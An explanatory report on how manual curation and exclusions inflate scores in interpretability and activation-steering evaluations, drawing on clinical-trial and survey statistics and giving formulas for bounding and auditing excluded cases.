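# Selection effects from manual curation in interpretability and steering evaluations

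## How interpretability methods are tested and where cases drop out

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers build tools that read information from a model's internal state, identify which parts produce a behaviour, or change the behaviour by altering those parts. They test each tool on a set of examples and usually publish an average over that set, such as the share of prompts on which an intervention worked. Teams nearly always discard some examples before computing the average, for instance because the model got a question wrong before any intervention or because a modified model produced gibberish. If the discarded examples would have scored differently from the rest, removing them shifts the average, which statisticians call a selection effect.

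*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists cherry-picking among the field's evaluation problems. According to the survey, papers often report results on hand-picked examples or on capabilities where a method does well, and may leave out failures and coverage statistics (how many cases the method handled at all). A good deal of selection also comes from routine curation that most reviewers would approve of.

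### Activations and the five kinds of method

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this running list, the residual stream, as the channel that connects the model's blocks. The numbers computed at any point inside the model are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. A list of numbers also marks a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers have found that models sometimes represent a recognisable concept as a direction in that space. Much of the work below involves finding such directions and then reading or altering them.

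A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled sentences, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels. The probe succeeds if it labels new sentences correctly and clearly outperforms a comparison probe trained on random labels. Barez and colleagues stress that even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

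A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute one is to subtract the average activation over examples of the unwanted behaviour from the average over examples of the wanted behaviour. During generation, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a typical criterion, under which steering succeeds if it makes the output express the target concept better without reducing the general quality of the response.

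Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is called an SAE feature. A feature counts as interpretable if a short description, usually written by a language model, predicts which new texts will activate it. Researchers also use features for steering, and then judge them by the criterion for steering vectors.

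A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a task. It succeeds if the model still performs the task when the researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit with reference values.

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a model, typically to its weights, meant to make it output a different fact. The edit succeeds if the model outputs the new answer when prompted and its behaviour on unrelated topics doesn't change.

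### One steering test, from the pool to the percentage

Suppose a team wants a chat model to answer in a formal tone. It has built a steering vector from pairs of formal and casual replies, and it plans to publish the percentage of prompts on which the vector works. Each prompt is one test case and is scored separately. A second language model, the judge, will rate the answers.

The team first draws a pool of prompts, perhaps from a public collection of user questions. An exclusion is a case that a team drew or attempted and then left out of the reported score, so nothing has been excluded yet. The pool still limits the evaluation, because no later calculation can recover results for a kind of prompt that was never drawn. Pools often come from general-purpose collections. For example, AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, samples its evaluation prompts from Alpaca-Eval, a general set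 of instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* objects that these prompts are not tailored to the concepts under test.

Somebody then reads the pool to check that the items are well formed, and removes duplicates and questions that break off mid-sentence. If the steering is meant to make answers formal, a request for a limerick is harder to judge, because it's unclear what a formal limerick would be. Someone who has already seen the steered answers may decide differently from someone who hasn't. Evaluations of other kinds of model need the same check. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) screened the cases in its image-editing benchmark, RIEBench, by eye.

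The team next runs every prompt without the vector and finds that some already get a formal answer, which leaves the vector nothing to change. Dropping these prompts is reasonable if the question is whether steering can turn a casual answer into a formal one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies the same logic to steering a model towards or away from calling an external tool. It tests steering towards tool use only on examples where the unsteered model calls no tool, and steering away only on examples where it calls one. Without that condition, a "flip rate" would include cases that could not flip. However, because the examples are chosen separately for each model, comparing two models also means comparing two sets of examples.

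Removing malformed or already-formal prompts counts as a pre-intervention exclusion, provided the team chose its criteria before applying the vector to those prompts.

The team next chooses what to steer with and how strongly. With SAE features there may be thousands of candidates, so the team has to filter them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies whether a model detects that steering has pushed it off topic. It excludes features that were strongly active in the unsteered responses, since those might be relevant to the prompt. Where labels are available, it also excludes features with abstract labels, on the reasoning that a model can more easily detect a concrete intrusion, such as sudden talk of Hawaiian tourism. These exclusions are reasonable for that experiment, but they mean the result applies to concrete, off-topic features and may not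 carry over to abstract ones.

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong, so teams test many combinations of layer and strength and pick from the results. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) considers only combinations whose average coherence rating clears a threshold, because the strongest steering degraded coherence, and it excludes combinations without a rating. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports maxima over all the layers and strengths tested. Reporting such a maximum is selection on the outcome, which means keeping cases, features or settings because they scored well on the reported measure or one close to it. Part of the best setting's lead may be luck on that particular set of questions.

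A team can avoid the problem by setting the steering strength without using scores on the behaviour it will report. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran the model on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour and adjusted each vector until it changed the model's output probabilities on those prompts by a fixed amount. Most steering tests don't need to go that far, but tuning on a separate set of prompts takes little extra work.

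With the setting fixed, the team runs the test and reads the answers. Some have collapsed into repeated phrases or strings of punctuation, and the team throws them out. This is an exclusion after the intervention, because the vector may have caused the collapse. Screening such outputs makes sense because, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns, automatic judges may count degenerate text as a steering success even though it shows no meaningful control of behaviour. Instead of deleting the broken answers, the team could keep them and count them as failures, which would give a different success rate.

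Scoring rules that count coherence as part of success take the latter approach. The rubric in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) counts a response as a success only if it contains the concept and is still coherent and relevant to the prompt. AxBench, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) explains, takes the harmonic mean of separate ratings for concept, fluency and relevance. A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest rating, so incoherent text full of the target concept scores low.

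Deleting answers is also common, and careful teams document their rules for doing so. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which tests fine-tuned rather than steered models, lists its filters in the order the code applies them. In some experiments, the code first removes answers of the wrong type, such as program code where a conversational reply was due. It then removes answers at or below a coherence threshold, followed by answers without a numerical alignment rating, and labels the rest as misaligned or not. The last filter can raise the misaligned share of the remaining answers, because it can remove refusals along with gibberish when the judge returns "refusal" instead of a number.

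Finally, the team chooses a few answers to print in its paper, and it will probably choose good ones. Anthropic's researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their attribution graphs, diagrams of the internal steps behind a single output, gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlight are success cases. Plots involve similar choices. *Behavioral Couplings* shows only some of the tested strengths in its figures, for readability. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) connects the points on its curves only where fluency stays above a threshold, but it plots the remaining points as unconnected markers, so readers can still see where fluency dropped.

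### Kept-only and full-sample scores

People use "cherry-picking" for choosing cases, features or settings, and illustrations, but these choices affect results differently. Choosing cases changes the set over which the percentage is calculated. Choosing features or settings can raise the score even if every prompt stays in the test, because the published setting is the best-scoring of many. Choosing illustrations affects only what readers take to be a typical result. Researchers can be strict about one choice and loose about another, so reviewers should ask about each separately.

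The kept-only score is the average result over the cases a team kept, and the full-sample score is the average over every case it drew, including those it left out. Most papers that exclude cases report the kept-only score. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead computes its rates over the full set of prompts, including those that produced incoherent outputs.

Calculating a full-sample score requires a result for each excluded case. A broken output is easy to include because the team can count it as a failure. If the team removed a prompt before applying the steering vector, there is no result, so they must either run the prompt or work out how much the missing result could change the score.

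Whether the full-sample score is better than the kept-only score depends on which cases were dropped and what the score is meant to measure. Some prompts already drew a formal answer without steering. If the team counts formal answers, putting those prompts back will probably raise the percentage, even though the vector didn't make those answers formal. If it counts switches from casual to formal, the percentage falls, because each of those prompts counts as a failure even though there was no casual answer to change. The kept-only score is the right one for measuring how well the vector works on casual answers. Leaving out broken outputs, however, overstates how often steering delivers a usable formal answer, because anyone who uses the vector in practice will get those outputs too.

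Exclusions are often justified, and the studies above disclose them, though the rule is sometimes in an appendix. They become a problem when a claim covers more than the cases kept. The formal-tone test may have found that the vector turns casual answers formal in most cases where the text stays coherent, but the claim "the vector makes the model formal" would also cover prompts that the team removed and outputs that it discarded. Tests of features can have the same problem. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages its interpretability score over features drawn at random, but only from those that had already passed filters on how strongly and in how many contexts they activate. The average therefore represents the features that passed and gives no information about the other learned features.

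It is hard to say how often papers claim more than their cases support, because readers cannot check this when a paper omits coverage statistics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judged that evaluations on tasks that were not cherry-picked were still relatively uncommon, and warned that the field might drift towards methods that work only in best-case scenarios. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success before they apply a method. Researchers who do this can compare each case they later exclude with the claim they set out to test.

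## Deciding which cases a claim covers

Researchers should write down their claim and the cases it covers before they look at any results. If they wait, they can make almost any exclusion look reasonable by narrowing the claim to fit the remaining cases.

### Three claims that need different cases

The most modest claim a team can make about a method is that it can work. One convincing case is enough to support it, and the team may search anywhere for that case.

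Papers on circuits often claim to describe the mechanism a model uses when it performs a task correctly. This claim covers every case in which the unmodified model succeeds, including those the proposed circuit doesn't explain. It doesn't cover failures, because nobody can find the mechanism behind a correct answer in a prompt that the model got wrong.

The claim "this works on requests users send" covers the most cases. To support it, the team needs a sample of real requests, including ones with typos, and has to count broken outputs as failures.

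Medical researchers make a similar distinction. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* separates efficacy, the effect of a treatment under ideal delivery and uptake, from effectiveness, the average effect of offering it to people who may not follow it. Both numbers are useful, but effectiveness may well be lower, so they aren't interchangeable.

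Interpretability papers often don't state which cases their claims cover. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that authors should name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the method had established. A recurring problem was that papers stated a finding from a single set of prompts as if it held generally. These judgments depend on how people usually read verbs such as "encodes", so the study measures loose wording, not wrong results.

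Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for a section listing the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims. They found none in ten papers, and two coders working mainly from titles and abstracts found none in a set of 30. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they picked the ten papers by hand, so the audit can't show how common the omission is.

A usable claim fits in one sentence. For the formal-tone test, it might read: "Among English questions in our pool that the model answers casually without steering, the vector produces a coherent formal answer in X% of cases." Once the team has written this down, it can drop prompts that the model already answers formally without steering, but not incoherent steered answers. Four kinds of exclusion affect such a claim differently.

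| Kind of exclusion | Example from the formal-tone test | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty item | A duplicate prompt | Narrows the claim to well-formed items |
| Case chosen by the model's unaided behaviour | A prompt that already gets a formal answer | Narrows the claim to cases that pass the filter |
| Case dropped after the intervention | A steered answer that collapses into repeated phrases | Can break the comparison between treated and untreated cases |
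| Selection on the outcome | A strength kept because it scored best on the test prompts | Makes the score circular |

### Faulty items

There is a strong argument for removing faulty items. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions in a test of knowledge edits, a perfect method will score 90%. Removing those questions removes noise and hardly changes what the test covers.

People tend to inspect failures more closely than successes, which can raise a score even when every removal is justified. Suppose a method succeeds on 120 of 200 items, and 12 of the successes and 8 of the failures are on faulty items. If the team removes all 20 faulty items, it reports 108 out of 180, which is still 60%. If it checks only the failures, it removes 8 items and reports 120 out of 192, or 62.5%.

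Clinical trials have the same problem when a patient turns out not to have met the entry criteria. The analysis plan for a vitamin C trial, *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial*, allows late exclusion of such a patient only if the information about ineligibility was available at randomisation, the patient did not receive the assigned treatment, blinding held, and two committee members who don't know the patient's group agree that the enrolment was a mistake. In an interpretability test, this would mean that the fault is visible in the item as drawn, nobody has run the method on it yet, and two reviewers who haven't seen any results agree that the item is faulty. A team that discovers a fault later can apply the same check to every item, including successes, and report the score before and after removing the faulty ones.

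Whether an item is faulty can also depend on the claim, although a wrong answer key is always a fault. A question that breaks off mid-sentence is a nuisance in a test of whether steering can work at all, but a claim about user requests has to cover such questions because users send them. Ambiguous items are not faulty, and leaving them out can make a classifier look more accurate than it is, which medical researchers call spectrum bias.

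### Cases chosen by the model's unaided behaviour

Many teams first run the model without their method and keep only the cases with a certain result, such as a correct answer or a casual tone. They usually argue that the other cases can't show the effect, since an answer that is already formal can't switch to formal. A claim about how the model succeeds by definition covers only the cases where it succeeds, so this filter is part of the claim.

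The closest medical parallel is the run-in period. Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers give all candidates a placebo or the drug for a while, then admit only those who took their pills and tolerated them. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* supports run-ins with figures from ASCEND, a trial conducted by mail. More than 40% of the eligible people who entered its placebo run-in never reached randomisation, mostly because they didn't want to continue or didn't return questionnaires. Including them would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power", since people who don't take a drug can't show its effect. Steering tests are diluted in the same way. If a vector turns half of all casual answers formal, but 40% of the prompts had formal answers to begin with, the switch rate over all prompts is only 30%.

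Screening participants with a run-in narrows the claim, and the people who drop out are not a random sample. *Randomized controlled trials: who fails run-in?* found that, among participants in one trial who took a placebo during the run-in, those who reported side effects had about twelve times the odds of failing it. Ordinary entry criteria can narrow a trial even more. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* examined 305 trials and estimated that more than half would exclude over 75% of the patients seen in practice.

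Narrowing the population doesn't necessarily raise the score. *Effect of a Run-In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 trials of cardiovascular drugs that used a run-in with 111 that didn't, matched by drug class, patients and outcome. Treatment cut the risk of cardiovascular events by 17% in the trials with a run-in and by 12% in those without. The ratio of the relative risks was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.01), so the difference could be due to chance. The effect may be different in psychiatric trials. *Run-in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* cites a review in which antidepressants for children looked 15% more effective in trials with a run-in. One possible reason is that psychiatric run-ins can remove people who improve on placebo, which is very close to selecting on the outcome itself.

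The parallel with interpretability is also weakest here. A heart-drug run-in checks whether people take their pills, which is only loosely related to whether they have a heart attack. Interpretability filters often check the same behaviour the test scores, such as whether the model answers correctly, so the reassuring result from Murphy and colleagues may not apply to them.

When a model samples its answers, chance can also make steering look more effective than it is. Suppose the model answers any given prompt formally 20% of the time, and the team runs each prompt once and keeps those that drew a casual answer. If the team ran the kept prompts again without the vector, about 20% of the answers would be formal. If it instead compared steered answers with the first run, it could mistake these chance switches for an effect of steering. The team can avoid this by running the kept prompts a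 second time without the vector and using that run as the baseline.

Interpretability researchers can usually run the prompts they excluded, whereas medical researchers who drop someone from a trial after the run-in period can't find out how the drug would have worked for that person. A team that filtered out 40% of its prompts can often test them in an afternoon, unless each case needs hours of manual analysis. Statistical power is therefore a weaker reason for filtering than it is in medicine, and it hardly justifies filtering when the claim is about user requests.

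### Cases dropped after the intervention

Some patients in clinical trials stop taking their drugs, switch treatments or drop out, and researchers have to decide how to handle them in the analysis. The standard approach is intention-to-treat analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, defines this as an analysis that includes outcomes from all participants in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the treatment. A per-protocol analysis includes only participants who completed the study without major deviations.

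Per-protocol analysis can mislead, even though it sounds fairer to the drug, as the Coronary Drug Project showed. In this trial of men who had survived a heart attack, those who reliably took their placebo lived longer than those who didn't. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, found a 10.9-percentage-point gap in five-year survival. After they adjusted for what the trial recorded about the men's health and habits before and after randomisation, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The placebo probably did nothing, and the men who reliably took it were in better shape to begin with. Prompts on which steered text stays coherent may likewise be the easy ones, and few teams record prompt difficulty in as much detail as that trial recorded the men's health.

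Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, ran a survey experiment that shows how much splitting a sample by a variable measured after treatment can distort a comparison. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge, Allison Eid. A random half also read that Donald Trump had listed Eid as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split the sample by how close people felt to Eid politically, which they had measured after people read the biography. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.257 points among those who felt close to Eid and lower it by 0.460 points among the rest.

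Neither subgroup result is a real effect. The endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to Eid after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading about it. Splitting people by how close they felt therefore undid the randomisation. Montgomery and colleagues also reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 controlled for or selected on something measured after treatment. About a quarter of the 75 dropped cases or analysed subsets on that basis. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

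Medical researchers have tried to measure how much such exclusions matter. In *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009) compared results within 14 meta-analyses covering 167 osteoarthritis trials. In 128 of these trials, patients had been left out of the analysis or it was unclear whether they had. Those trials reported more pain relief than the rest by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.29 more to 0.04 less. The spread across individual meta-analyses is more informative than the average, as the difference ranged from 0.82 more to 0.35 less. When Nüesch and colleagues kept only the trials that had analysed everyone, six of the 14 meta-analyses lost statistical significance, partly because the typical meta-analysis shrank from 11 trials to two. They argue that lost power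 was not the only reason.

Trials that exclude patients may also differ from other trials in quality, so a cleaner test puts the missing patients back into the same trials. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes how researchers did this for about 1,800 excluded patients across 133 cancer trials. Leaving them out had favoured the new treatments, mostly by a small amount. In soft tissue sarcoma, chemotherapy appeared to cut the death rate by 15% among the patients in the original analyses (a kept-only score, in this report's terms) and by 10% with everyone included (a full-sample score).

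How patients come to be left out of a trial's analysis may matter more than how many are left out. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review, reports that trials with a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, which lets researchers exclude some patients, showed larger effects than trials with the standard version. Trials that lost more than 20% of their patients did not show larger effects than the others. Each finding comes from a single study, so this is only weak evidence that exclusions involving discretion deserve the most attention.

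A patient gets one treatment, but a team can run the same prompt with and without the vector, which helps when cases are dropped. If the team drops a broken steered answer together with the unsteered answer to the same prompt, both sides still contain the same prompts. The result then holds for prompts that still get usable answers under steering, although nobody can tell which those are without trying them. The comparison is no longer valid if the team drops cases from one side only, or compares two vectors on different sets of remaining prompts.

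Suppose a test has 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. Vector A gives no broken answers and produces formal answers to 90 easy prompts and 40 hard ones, or 65% overall. Vector B also succeeds on 90 easy prompts, but it gives broken answers to 80 hard ones and succeeds on 8 of the remaining 20. Deleting the broken answers raises B's score from 49% (98 of 200) to 82% (98 of 120), well above A's. B is no better than A on either kind of prompt, and it scores higher because the deletion removes most of the hard prompts from its total.

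One reason to filter is that some outcomes are undefined for some cases. A string of punctuation, for example, has no tone. But filtering can also make the groups being compared different. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from non-Latino white names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. Because the name affected who replied, the two sets of replies may come from different sorts of official. An outcome that every case has is better, such as "sent a friendly reply" or "gave a coherent formal answer", with everything else counted as a no. A team that still wants to know how formal the coherent answers were can report that separately, next to the share of answers that were coherent with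 and without steering.

Counting every case is also easier in these evaluations than in a clinical trial, where a patient lost to follow-up leaves no result. Evaluators can count a broken answer as a failure, so only a few cases are missing, such as those where a run crashed or the judge returned no rating.

### Selection on the outcome

Holman, Piper and colleagues (2016), in *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?*, simulated how much selecting on the outcome distorts animal research. They generated thousands of experiments with eight animals in each of two groups and no real difference between the groups. With all the animals included, about 5% of the experiments were statistically significant, as expected by chance. Removing the three animals that most contradicted the expected effect raised this to 23%. Removing one unhelpful outlier from each group raised the rate from 4.7% to 46%, although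 only a minority of experiments contain such outliers.

Interpretability tests usually have more than 16 cases, but a larger sample doesn't always prevent inflated effects. In Holman and colleagues' simulations, losing three animals mattered less in larger groups, but removing 20% of the animals inflated the effects however large the groups were. A team that discards a fifth of its prompts for scoring badly therefore can't rely on having started with a thousand to prevent this inflation.

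The same paper looked for missing animals in 522 published stroke and cancer experiments. More than half gave too little information to tell whether any had gone missing. In 53, the numbers clearly didn't add up, and only 14 of those explained why. The largest effects were in papers whose numbers matched, not in experiments with visible losses, perhaps because some authors had left lost animals out of both the methods and the results. The survey therefore can't establish how much selective removal has distorted the literature, though the simulation gives a good idea of what it could do.

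The best argument for selecting on the outcome is that an existence proof needs only one good case. If a researcher finds a single feature that reliably makes a model answer formally, the thousands that do nothing don't count against it. Searching for such a feature is sensible, but the search can also turn up a fluke. If a researcher tests 1,000 useless features on ten prompts each, and the model has a 10% chance of answering each prompt formally anyway, on average one or two features will score at least five out of ten by luck. The top score therefore doesn't yet show that the feature works. If the feature still scores about half on a hundred new prompts, it works, and the paper can say so as long as it also gives the number of features tried.

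## Calculating how far exclusions can move a score

The difference between the score on the kept cases and the score on the full sample depends on how many cases the team left out and how differently those cases would have scored. A team that knows both can calculate the difference exactly. If it knows only how many cases it left out, it can calculate the largest possible difference.

### The basic identity

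Call the kept-only score K, the average over the excluded cases E, and the full-sample score T. The team kept a fraction f of the cases, so the full-sample score is a weighted average of the two groups:

T = fK + (1 − f)E

Subtracting T from K gives the amount by which the exclusions raised the score:

K − T = (1 − f)(K − E)

Suppose a team draws 450 prompts and keeps 300, so f is 2/3. The method succeeds on 240 of the kept prompts (80%) and would have succeeded on 60 of the 150 excluded ones (40%), for a total of 300 out of 450 (67%). The score on the kept prompts is therefore 13 points higher than the score on all 450 would have been. This difference is a third of the 40-point gap between the kept and excluded prompts.

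The total number of cases doesn't appear in the formula, so the difference would still be 13 points with 45,000 prompts in the same proportions. The excluded share limits the difference, and a filter that removes 2% of the cases can't move a success rate by more than 2 points. If a paper gives both scores and the kept share, readers can use the formula to calculate the method's score on the excluded cases.

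### The correlation form

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the same difference in another way, to describe surveys in which some people answer and others don't. Give every case a marker R, which is 1 if the team kept the case and 0 if it didn't. Let ρ be the correlation between R and the score, and σ the standard deviation of the score over all the cases drawn. Then:

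K − T = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The formula follows from the covariance of R and the score, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. R times the score equals the score for a kept case and zero for an excluded one, so its average is fK. The product of the averages is fT, so the covariance is f(K − T). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for the score, so ρ = f(K − T) / (σ√(f(1 − f))). Solving for K − T gives the formula.

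In the example, each prompt scores 1 or 0 and the average is 0.67, so σ is √(0.67 × 0.33), or about 0.47. The middle term is √(1/2), or about 0.71. The difference was 0.133, so the correlation between a prompt being kept and succeeding is 0.133 / (0.71 × 0.47), or about 0.4.

Meng stresses that the identity is exact and needs no assumption about how the cases were lost. The kept-only score is too high if the correlation is positive and too low if it is negative. If a team drops cases at random, the correlation is zero on average, though rarely exactly zero in any one sample. Dropping a random third of these 450 prompts would typically move the score up or down by about 1.6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a 13-point difference.

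This form is useful for comparing filters that keep different shares of the sample. The table gives the shift in a success rate that is 50% on the full sample.

| Kept share | Multiplier √((1 − f)/f) | Shift if ρ = 0.1 | Shift if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 67% | 0.71 | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 50% | 1 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 2 | 10 points | 20 points |
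| 10% | 3 | 15 points | 30 points |

When the kept share is very small, even a tiny correlation matters. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a survey about the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. With responses from 1% of eligible voters, the multiplier is about 10, and Meng calculated that 2.3 million such responses would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people. A filter that keeps 1% of a model's SAE features has the same multiplier. Filters on prompts typically keep far more than 1%, but a filter such as "the model answered correctly" may correlate much more strongly with success.

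The kept cases alone don't reveal the correlation, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out. To estimate it, a team needs results for some excluded cases or an outside figure for the full-sample score. The identity also covers only errors that come from selection, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects to judging surveys by it because they have other sources of error. In a steering test, for example, a judge that rates stilted answers as formal would distort the score even if the team kept every prompt.

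### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the team never ran the 150 excluded prompts. It then doesn't know E, but E has to be somewhere between 0% and 100%. If the method would have failed on all 150, the full-sample score is 240 out of 450, or 53%. If it would have succeeded on all of them, the score is 390 out of 450, or 87%. For a score that can range from L to U, the general formula is:

fK + (1 − f)L ≤ T ≤ fK + (1 − f)U

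The width of the interval is the excluded share times the range of the score, here a third of 100 points. With a kept-only score of 80%, the full-sample score could be up to 27 points lower or 7 points higher, so including the missing cases can lower a high score more than it can raise it.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, applied these bounds to a US survey that sampled 6,812 young people in 1979 and asked about their jobs in 1991. Of the 5,556 who answered, 78% were employed. Because 18% of the sample was missing, employment in the whole group could have been anywhere from 64% to 82%. Sampling error added little to this range, since the confidence interval around each end was less than three points wide.

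Drawing more cases doesn't narrow the bounds. As Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a larger sample also contains more missing outcomes. If the team drew ten times as many prompts and its filter again removed a third of them, the bounds would still be 33 points apart.

Many researchers find such intervals too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, later took this view. Researchers usually assume instead that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is even harder to defend when a team designed the filter to remove cases where its method couldn't work.

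Adjusting for missing cases can also go wrong without anyone noticing. When Horowitz and Manski applied the survey's official weights, the employment estimate rose from 78.0% to 79.6%. For the higher estimate to be right, about 87% of the people with missing answers would have had to be employed, but other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to be employed than those who stayed.

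A team can often narrow the interval with an assumption that readers will accept. For example, if the excluded prompts are no easier than the kept ones, the full-sample score can't exceed 80%, so the interval runs from 53% to 80%. The team can also calculate how low the success rate on the excluded prompts would have to be for its claim to fail. To claim that the method works on more than 60% of all prompts, it needs more than 270 successes out of 450. It already has 240, so the claim is true if the method succeeds on more than 30 (20%) of the 150 excluded prompts. Readers may be able to judge whether that is likely even if they can't estimate the actual rate.

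### Auditing a sample of the excluded cases

If the team can run the excluded prompts, a random sample of them is enough to narrow the range. Suppose it runs 30 of the 150 and the method succeeds on 12 (40%). A 95% confidence interval for the success rate on all 150 is then roughly 24% to 56%, which puts the full-sample score between 61% and 72%. That range for the score is 11 points wide instead of 33, but it has only 95% confidence, whereas the worst-case bounds are certain.

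As a rule of thumb, auditing m randomly chosen cases leaves an interval at most about 2/√m times as wide as the worst-case bounds, so 16 cases halve the width and 100 cut it to a fifth. The rule assumes that the error in the audited rate is normally distributed, which is inaccurate for very small audits and for rates close to 0% or 100%. For example, if all 30 audited prompts failed, the success rate among the excluded cases would probably be below 10%, so the full-sample score would be between 53% and about 57%.

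An audit helps most when the filter removed a large share of the cases. If it removed 3%, the worst-case bounds are only 3 points apart, and the team can report them without an audit. The team has to draw the audited cases at random from the excluded ones, because choosing the prompts that look most reasonable would reintroduce selection bias.

Survey researchers call this approach double sampling, and it dates back to Neyman (1938) and Hansen and Hurwitz (1946). *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) extended it to experiments in which some people don't respond to the follow-up either. In one survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 people did not complete the second questionnaire. Worst-case bounds on the effect of reading an article about political division ran from −1.54 to 1.71 points on a scale from 0 to 6, because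 the uncertainty in the two groups adds up when their difference is calculated. The researchers then offered 100 randomly chosen non-respondents four dollars instead of one, and 72 of them answered. Applying the worst case only to people who had not responded to either request narrowed the bounds to between −0.34 and 0.57. These bounds still include zero, so the article may have had no effect, but they rule out a large one.

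The method depends on an assumption that Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability: a case would have had the same outcome in the first round as in the follow-up. A long delay or a change in how the question is asked could violate this assumption. In a test of a language model, the team should use the same model version, settings and judge as in the original run. If 3 of the 30 audited cases crash or lack a rating again, they still need worst-case treatment, which would add about 3 points to the width of the interval.

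### Why the best of many candidates look better than they are

Selecting features by their measured scores inflates the average beyond the effect of excluding cases, because the top features in a noisy ranking owe part of their lead to luck. A team can estimate this extra inflation.

Suppose a team tests many steering features on 25 prompts each and keeps the top-scoring tenth. The features' true success rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing on 25 prompts adds random error with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 9²), or about 13.4 points.

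If the measured scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen features therefore appear to score 30 + 1.755 × 13.4, or about 54%. But only about 56% of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between features, and the rest is luck. On fresh prompts, the chosen features should keep about 56% of their 24-point lead over the average and score about 43%.

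The calculation assumes that the true success rates and the random errors are both normally distributed, and that the errors have the same spread for every feature. This approximation is reasonable for the top tenth of a large group of features with middling success rates. It is poor if nearly all the features do nothing and a handful work very well, because the true rates are then far from normally distributed.

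The number of prompts per feature makes a large difference:

| Prompts per feature | Apparent score of the top tenth | Score on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 54% | 43% |
| 100 | 49% | 46% |
| 400 | 48% | 47% |

With more prompts, the apparent score falls while the features the team chooses get better. A team that compares two selection procedures by apparent score could therefore prefer the worse one.

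Stricter selection increases the inflation. By the same approximation, the best of 1,000 features would appear to score about 73% but would score about 54% on fresh prompts.

Testing the selected features on fresh prompts removes the luck from their score, but not the effect of leaving out the other features. In the original example, the apparent score is 24 points above the 30% average for all features. About 11 of those points are luck, and the other 13 are real because the selected features are better than most. A team can honestly report 43% for its selected features, but a reader who picks a feature at random should expect 30%. Filters on steering features can raise a score in both ways at once.

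### Circular analysis in brain imaging

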